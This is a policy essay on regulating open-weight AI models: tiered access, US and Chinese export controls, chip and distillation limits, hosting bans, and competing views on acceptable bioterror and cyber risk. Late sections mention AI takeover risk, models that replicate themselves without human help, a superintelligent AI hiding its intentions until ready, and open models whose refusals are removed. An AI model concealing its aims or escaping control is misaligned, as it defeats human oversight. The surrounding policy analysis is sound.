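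MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail testing would face a legal challenge in the United States, where some commenters on the NTIA report argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. The pass mark for a test can also be wrong. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that some judgements will be wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that an open model which passes by mistake spreads worldwide.

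CFG wants to replace the choice between open and closed with several tiers of access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. CFG cites as precedents dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive biomedical data with approved researchers. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled sandbox without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of the open tiers.

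Any approved user can leak weights obtained through a restricted download. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it is little better than a closed service for a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own premises.

Staged release widens access gradually so that problems can appear before the next stage. GLM-5.3 went through a short version of this, in which security partners vetted it for two weeks. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research on a model's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and few companies will wait that long while competitors release new models.

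The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests attaching a condition to the antitrust protection that American AI companies want so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Companies that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The main aim is to compete with Chinese models, though, and the scheme wouldn't bind companies that didn't claim the protection.

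### What export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare calls the licence requirement the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government later reversed the requirement.

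The order worked, even too well, because Anthropic still controlled the servers. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer shut off access to them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint has to be a place where a person or company can still refuse access, which in practice means the unpublished weights, the chips, or the services that store and run models.

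The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department judged at the time that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. The department rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

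The exemption also created a perverse incentive for foreign developers to escape the rule by publishing their models' weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered the weights of advanced models that foreign developers trained on US-controlled hardware, unless they made those weights public.

### Chips and distillation

Chip controls slow down developers whether or not they care about safety, and nobody has to decide which models are dangerous. The latest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* says American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppliers also need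 licences to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk of diversion.

The rule may already be delaying open-weight models. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one anonymous source said the restrictions could push it into early 2027 or later. Another anonymous source, familiar with Moonshot, said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule can't fully explain any delay to GLM-5.5, since it came into force in the month the model was due.

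Chinese companies also have other sources of computing power. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that they have built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, though far fewer than they need. It also reports that they are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local companies with no obvious link to China. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that works, American chip controls will be less effective.

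Limits on distillation are narrower. They apply to the customers of closed models, and the provider has to enforce them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic has stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such measures will take effect sooner than limits on computing, because Chinese companies use distilled data to refine existing models between major releases. Computing limits do more to delay the next generation. But Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation, and if that is true, stopping distillation completely would have made little difference to that model. Providers also have to recognise users who break the rules, and the biology platform that Anthropic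 banned in 2026 was back within days.

### Hosts and business users

MacCarthy argues that a ban on published weights could be enforced, contrary to a common claim. People get models from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He compares such a ban to gun control, which doesn't disarm every criminal but still makes the public safer.

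His argument works better for running a large model than for obtaining one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, which is common, they make a file of about 1.4 terabytes that fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model at a useful speed would take about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few people own that many. NTIA similarly says that takedown requests may work better against large models because these are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

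Copies are much harder to control. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, describe a growing number of groups that specialise in repackaging, compressing and adapting models. A host would have to recognise a banned model even after these groups had renamed, compressed and retrained it.

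Hosting rules could still reduce casual misuse. Hugging Face could remove the thousands of models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and many people would not bother to look elsewhere. Stricter rules might also have applied to the ARTEX users who relied on outside providers. MacCarthy admits that foreign data centres are the real enforcement problem and says the answer is cooperation with other governments, above all China's.

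Banning companies from using Chinese models would do much less against attackers because, as Amodei has pointed out, they are rarely law-abiding American businesses. It would also be expensive. In August, Rogin and Frankel reported in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models. Defenders such as Hugging Face would also lose the use of Chinese models.

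Threatening a ban may be more useful than imposing one. MacCarthy wants to require all developers, including Chinese ones, to follow American safety rules if they want access to the American market. That could influence a company such as Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud, but not a developer that doesn't need American customers.

Sophie Kim, who writes The Counterfactual, divides US policy options into four classes. Three of them would apply only if the government found the risk from open-weight models unacceptable, for example after standardised tests of dangerous abilities. Requiring such a finding is sensible for measures such as bans, which inconvenience ordinary users much more than determined attackers. She hopes that better safeguards will make all three classes unnecessary.

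### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. A government panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhou reports that by mid-October the administration had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation. American efforts consisted of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. The chip rule followed in November.

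The European Union goes further on testing. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer then has to evaluate it even if the weights are open. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models were trained with about twice that many. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. CFG notes that the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are so hard to monitor afterwards. The Act applies to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, and under its timetable the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. But they don't need the Commission's approval before they publish, and the threat of a fine does little to deter a company with no European business.

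China could have the most influence, because its companies make the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on advanced AI. The ministry's stated reasons include misuse by non-state actors against critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three conditions:

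- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition in October. Only four, including Kimi K3, met the second, which is a size limit, and a developer can avoid it by making its next model slightly smaller. The size limit also wouldn't cover GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber, or DeepSeek's Flash models, which were popular with ARTEX users. The third condition might cover them, but different organisations rank models differently and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

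The draft would also prohibit exporting AI that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, if the AI meets certain technical thresholds, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

For most open releases, however, the licence would be automatic. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. As drafted, the controls would give officials advance notice of most releases but would not stop them.

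The consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. According to the Chinese law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), this duty covers licensing a model's weights abroad, and companies should not treat the easier terms for open source as already in force.

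Stricter rules may follow. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register basic open models with the government, submit frontier models to a security assessment, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. These are academics' suggestions, but they are close to what many Western critics of open weights want.

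Much of the harm from China's draft export controls would fall on other countries. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, explains that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen and that Indian companies face uncertainty about future releases. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in an article on what the draft means for AI sovereignty, sees a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. Countries could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones. The draft would still let Chinese companies sell access over the internet, but countries that relied on this would again depend on a foreign provider that could cut them off.

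### One developer outside the rules

All these measures have a single-defector problem, because one capable developer outside the rules can supply everyone. NTIA noted in 2024 that the risks would persist regardless of American policy if other capable countries didn't restrict weights too. CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need stricter protections, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, but DeepSeek didn't have to show that R1 was safe before releasing it.

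A release rule delays the spread of new open-weight capabilities by roughly as long as the best open-weight developer outside the rule lags behind the best one it covers. A rule that covered only American developers would cause almost no delay today, because Chinese open-weight models are ahead. If the rule also covered Chinese developers, and the next best were nine months behind (an invented figure), the delay would be about nine months. The gap might shrink, because restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, as NTIA warned.

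But a defector must be able to train such a model, and training one at the frontier still takes a great deal of computing power. There are therefore few potential defectors, and most are in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments could cover nearly all of them for now. Both have said they worry about misuse, but neither has agreed to restrict open weights.

Some evidence also suggests that rules affect what large developers publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models after China proposed an export ban, but before any ban was in force. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

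The proposal may not be the only cause of these changes. Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship, Qwen 3 Max, closed, and its managers had wanted to earn more from selling access. The reductions in cyber skills may not last, because users could probably restore the skills by fine-tuning if the companies only trained finished models not to show them.

A rule that delays the most capable releases by six months would give software companies six more months to fix flaws. The delay would have to last years to help as much with biology, and as training gets cheaper, more developers not covered by the rule will be able to build equally capable models.

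## How much risk is acceptable: the case for releasing anyway

Better safeguards and limits on distribution can lower the danger from open weights, but neither removes it, so someone still has to decide how much danger to accept. The fifth premise of the argument against frontier releases is that the remaining harm is more than society should bear. Many people who accept much of the technical evidence reject this premise. They give four main reasons:

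- a release adds little to dangers that already exist
- its benefits outweigh its harms
- restricting open weights creates other dangers, such as concentrated power
- the first attacks will be small, and society will adapt before large ones come

### Same odds, different decisions

Risk tolerance is the amount of expected or worst-case harm that a decision-maker will accept for given benefits. People with different risk tolerances can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose two officials are considering two models, and both accept the following invented figures.

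| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance per year of an epidemic that kills 10 million | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Lives saved per year by wider access | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Decision by expected value | Release | Withhold |
| Decision under a cap of 0.1% | Withhold | Release |

The first official goes by expected value, multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The second caps worst-case harm, so that no release may add more than 0.1% to the annual chance of an event that kills 10 million people. They disagree about both models, and more research wouldn't help because they don't dispute any of the facts. Experience probably wouldn't settle it either, because the second official voted against Model A knowing it had about a 98% chance of going ten years without causing the epidemic.

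A cap makes sense if some losses are too large to recover from. An epidemic that killed 10 million people might also bring down hospitals and governments, which a count of deaths leaves out. The first official could reply by adding these effects to the expected harm, and could also object that the cap ignores benefits, since it would block Model A even if the model saved a million lives a year. The cap is also easy to get around by spreading the risk over several releases. Ten releases that each add 0.05% would all pass, though together they add about 0.5%, so a sensible cap would have to cover all the releases in a given period.

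A usable cap on risk needs a probability as well as a size of harm, but existing rules don't settle how likely a disaster has to be before a developer should hold back. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the review of open problems discussed earlier, says that certain laws on frontier AI define a critical incident or risk partly by its size, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

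### Whether a release adds much

Marginal risk, which OpenAI weighed before it released gpt-oss, is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* on this comparison. They ask anyone who warns about open models to identify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, give evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They found that research at the time was not enough to assess the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

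Some newer evidence supports the view that open models add little risk, at least for conventional terrorism. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The article also draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using major frontier systems to improve their operations. A group that can already get such help from a closed model gains less from an open one.

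Tech Against Terrorism tested how more than 130 models answered requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open-weight and closed models had similar refusal scores. But every model whose guardrails had been removed failed, and one Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. These scores don't measure whether anyone could act on the answers. The organisation found no evidence that terrorists were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

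A closed provider that fails such a test can also improve its filters the next week, so the scores may not stay similar. In biology, where closed providers concentrate their filters, the best closed models already refuse far more often than any open-weight model that SecureBio tested.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the release. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same month. The annual chance of a disaster is 0.1% if neither goes ahead and 0.4% if one or both do. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other model will be available anyway, yet together the releases quadruple the risk. A government that can influence both companies should look at the combined effect. If it can influence only one, that company has a good argument against being restricted alone.

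### The industry letter

The best-known recent statement of the benefits of open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July 2026. It began with 25 signatories, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft put the number above 270 a day later. Microsoft's August list includes OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

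The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Competition would lower prices, and customers could keep control of their data and change suppliers. They ask the government to give researchers access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models and want narrower legal remedies for companies whose closed models have been unlawfully exploited.

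They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a released model and altered versions are hard to trace. But they think that cyber defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. Amodei replied three days later that he had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory tests.

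The letter's economic arguments are stronger than its treatment of catastrophic risk, which is its weakest part. It never mentions biological weapons, where the claim that defenders benefit from equal access is least convincing. The signatories don't say how dangerous a model would have to be before they would keep it closed. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw. But an open-weight model could already be on thousands of computers when it causes the harm that justifies the protection.

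Most of the benefits the signatories describe also do not require a frontier model. They themselves recommend reserving frontier-scale ability for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. A hospital that wants a private system for summarising records could probably use last year's model. To justify publishing the most capable model, the signatories would need to show what people gain from it that older open models don't already provide.

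Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use would also help some signatories sell chips. The benefits may still be real, but neither the companies' enthusiasm nor the number of signatories helps measure them.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt has argued for accepting these releases despite a large expected death toll. His June 2025 essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, considers open-weight models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody released them and closed models had good safeguards against this misuse.

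Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a severe pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and says open-weight models at this level would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". These figures don't quite fit together:

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000 at that probability, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt may have roughly this in mind, because he says some possible death tolls are far above the typical one. The threefold difference is also small compared with his uncertainty about how many competent bioterrorists there are. Vasco Grilo, who commented on the essay, used the death rates of epidemics since 1900 to calculate an average of 2.36 million deaths a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's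 100,000 would raise the toll by about 4%.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, reached a lower figure with a more formal model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The model covers only individuals and very small groups, and assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further precautions, the annual chance that such an individual or group starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000.

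Righetti therefore expects a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic than Greenblatt does, but far fewer deaths per epidemic. His central estimate is 2.5 million. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed his work. Their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with such AI, compared with 2,000 without it.

Both authors are largely guessing. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths once AI reaches this level is 1,200 to 305,000. An official who valued the benefits of release at 30,000 lives a year could pick a figure from that range to justify either decision. A risk cap has the same problem, since his range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to 13%.

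### Why Greenblatt would still not oppose release

Greenblatt values each life lost at between $1 million and $10 million, after allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This makes the annual cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1%, compared with selling access to the same model. He doubts they would. Counting only the ordinary benefits, he thinks releasing models at this level would do more harm than good.

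The risk that powerful AI systems escape human control changes his conclusion. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. He thinks open weights help safety research because they let researchers outside the big companies study a model's internals, retrain it and remove its refusals. He also thinks public access to capable models makes people more aware of AI's dangers, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

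Open releases would need to reduce the expected loss only slightly for the calculation to favour them. A 20% expected loss from a world population of 8.2 billion is about 1.6 billion deaths. Each year of open releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that figure by one part in 16,000.

But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it is positive. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights may also help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that raised the expected loss by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths from release instead of offsetting them. He says he hasn't fully justified his view that the benefits are larger.

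The argument also depends on how likely one thinks a takeover is. If the expected loss from a takeover were 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people, open releases would have to reduce that loss by more than 1% every year to offset the harm they cause. Many supporters of open weights consider a takeover far-fetched, so if they accept Greenblatt's estimate of the harm and his doubts about the economic benefits, they should oppose releases at this level.

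Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, because they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company that made one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he thinks people whose main concern is AI takeover shouldn't campaign against these releases either, because the releases probably reduce that risk and opposing them would mean a damaging fight with the many people who like open models. He does want people concerned about takeover to hold companies to their published safety policies and to object when a company misleads the public about a model's dangers.

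He also guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, leaving 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. A company that releases such a model should at least filter its data and publicly support screening.

Greenblatt accepts an added 0.33% annual chance of a Covid-sized pandemic. Whether a cap on worst-case harm would rule out his position depends on which disasters the cap covers. A cap on deaths from misuse would block the release, but a cap on deaths from all AI disasters might allow it if the release made a takeover less likely.

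His support is also temporary. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can replicate and keep themselves running without human help. He expects the same, with less confidence, once models significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Open weights would also lose much of their value for safety research if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

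The first of these limits may be close. Willison reports that Anthropic writes 80% of its code with Claude Code, and that the open-weight Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model with an architecture like its own. Neither fact shows that algorithms are improving 1.5 times faster. But open-weight models could pass quickly through the range of abilities Greenblatt wrote about, between helping amateurs with biology and speeding up AI research.

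### Precaution and concentrated power

Ben Brooks argues against precaution in his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He argues that a risk estimate should reflect how confident people are in it, as well as the probability and size of the harm. By that standard, he considered the evidence for catastrophic misuse too weak to justify restrictions, since even the best models then gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

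He also says uncertainty favours closed companies, because a company that controls its servers can comply with licences, export rules and vague liability laws more easily than one whose model anyone can alter. Many proposed laws exempt models that were cheap to train, but their obligations begin just where open models become competitive. He says the likely result is "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies rent essential technology from a few large firms. The industry letter has a similar warning about "single points of failure".

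Brooks accepts some regulation, including restrictions on technology that has no plausible lawful use. If necessary, he would require developers to get an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to publish. He thinks this would give governments an early warning and make an overreaction less likely.

Brooks's burden of proof makes sense for harms that a government can correct later, but less sense for a release that nobody can undo. His rule always favours release when the evidence is poor, and in biology good evidence is especially slow to arrive. For example, the 2025 laboratory trial with novices was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. Under his rule, an inconclusive trial leads to the same decision as one that shows the model is harmless. His judgement that the advantages are negligible is also more than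 a year old, and attackers have since used open-weight models in the ARTEX break-ins.

Brooks could reply that restrictions are hard to reverse too. Once a few companies control a technology everyone depends on, they can use their money and influence to keep the rules that protect them. A government might also prefer to have few suppliers because it can pressure them. People can also lose a closed service suddenly, as they did when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

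Whether a restriction concentrates power in this way depends on its form. Delaying every open release by six months leaves the public six months further behind, but the gap doesn't keep growing. If a rule instead sets a maximum level of ability for open models, closed models will continue to improve after open ones stop, and the gap might be enormous after five years. Developers would also keep the restricted models for their own research, so the public could know less and less about what the strongest systems can do.

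Open weights only partly remedy concentrated power, however. They protect users from losing a model they already have, but don't give them a say in how the next one is built. Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware, and a company with a hundred times as many chips can do far more with the same weights. Brooks concedes that frontier models may become so expensive that only a few firms can make them, and that these firms may share them only for a time. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about self-reliance, noting that people can use an open model but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory can.

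### Waiting for the first small attack

Scott Alexander expects modest AI-aided attacks to bring a crackdown before extreme ones occur. Drawing on the 11 September attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in, he argues that people resent paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers where waiting for a first incident would be too late. He believes takeover by a superintelligent AI is one of these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

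Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more. Still, the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and most of the classic biological agents can't easily kill people on a vast scale. Early help from AI might raise an attack's toll from one death to two, and he thinks even that would panic the government.

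Past attackers' failures may be a poor guide to future risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. If that is why past attackers failed, a model that supplies the missing knowledge could suddenly make attacks more likely to succeed.

Alexander's own objection is that nobody may attempt an attack between the modest stage and the extreme one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, and t is the number of years between the two stages, then

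chance of no attempt = e^(−λt)

With one attempt every two years (λ = 0.5) and one year between the stages, the chance that no attempt gives a warning is about 61%. None of these rates comes from data.

| Attempts per year | 6 months between stages | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI raised the rate from 0.5 to 2 attacks a year, the chance of no warning in one year would fall from 61% to 14%. This is a fair point, but the extra attacks would also continue into the extreme stage, when any of them could cause a catastrophe.

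The table also optimistically treats every attempt as a useful warning. Police may stop an attack quietly, or never find out that the attacker used AI. If only half of the attempts are recognised as AI-aided, the 61% rises to 78%. If the government then needs six months to act, a warning has to come in the first half of the year, and the chance of not getting one in time rises to 88%. Even a prompt and enforceable ban would apply only to later releases, and an attacker could improve an older model with new tools or further training.

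So far, small incidents have had less effect than Alexander's theory predicts. Former Boko Haram members told a Homeland Security News Wire contributor that the group had been using AI since 2023, yet this became widely known only years later and brought no ban. Casper says that in an attack in India, people consulted models about making harmful substances such as ricin. AI-aided hacking has been in the news for much of 2026, but in December the United States still had no general ban on open weights. Perhaps these incidents were too minor, or involved closed models too often, to turn people against open ones.

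Alexander may still be right about a more serious attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations" more likely, including limits on distributing models and mandatory surveillance. Supporters of open weights might therefore prefer modest rules now. Alexander would rather wait, partly because he thinks campaigners for early restrictions would lose. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because open weights could protect people's independence from AI companies.

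His argument works best if harm grows slowly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which would give governments time to react. Gradual change is plausible for propaganda and conventional attacks, but an infectious disease can spread around the world from a single successful attack, so the first serious attack could be catastrophic.

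### Events that should change minds

People disagree about what to expect, so it helps if they say in advance which events would prove them wrong. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what caused it. The paper is about which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major one.

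Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he counts a terrorist attack as major if it crosses a legal threshold for either casualties or damage. He thinks a very large attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or an open-weight model. He also expects an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, based on a lag of about six months.

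The forecast about timing is useful because testers can soon check it. If no open-weight model comes close by the middle of 2027, people who assume a six-month lag should expect dangerous models to arrive later than they thought. If one does arrive and is widely used for a year or two without a major incident, they should worry less about what such models enable attackers to do. Casper expects a period of disruption in cybersecurity, though not necessarily a permanent one.

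His forecast about the source of an attack is harder to refute because it covers every open-weight model and every weakly protected closed one. It would be wrong if attackers used a closed model with the best available safeguards. Such an attack would undermine the claim that provider-side safeguards make closed models much safer, and therefore the case for stricter rules on open weights.

If someone carried out an attack with an altered open-weight model, investigators would have to compare it with what the attackers could have done without that model to judge whether its release had added risk. If an older model or a search engine would have given them the same help, the release added little. If they had failed with those and then succeeded with the new model, that would be the evidence of marginal risk that Kapoor asks for, and people who consider the risk negligible should change their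 minds.

The strongest evidence against Alexander's theory would be a first AI-aided biological attack that killed thousands. A series of small attacks that governments ignored would also count against it. The theory would gain support if an attack that killed only two or three people, far below Casper's threshold, led quickly to effective restrictions.

After any of these events, society would still have to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for the benefits. The events could narrow the range of estimates if investigators learn what happened. But if the attackers ran a downloaded model, nobody may ever find out which one or how much it helped them unless the police recover their computer.
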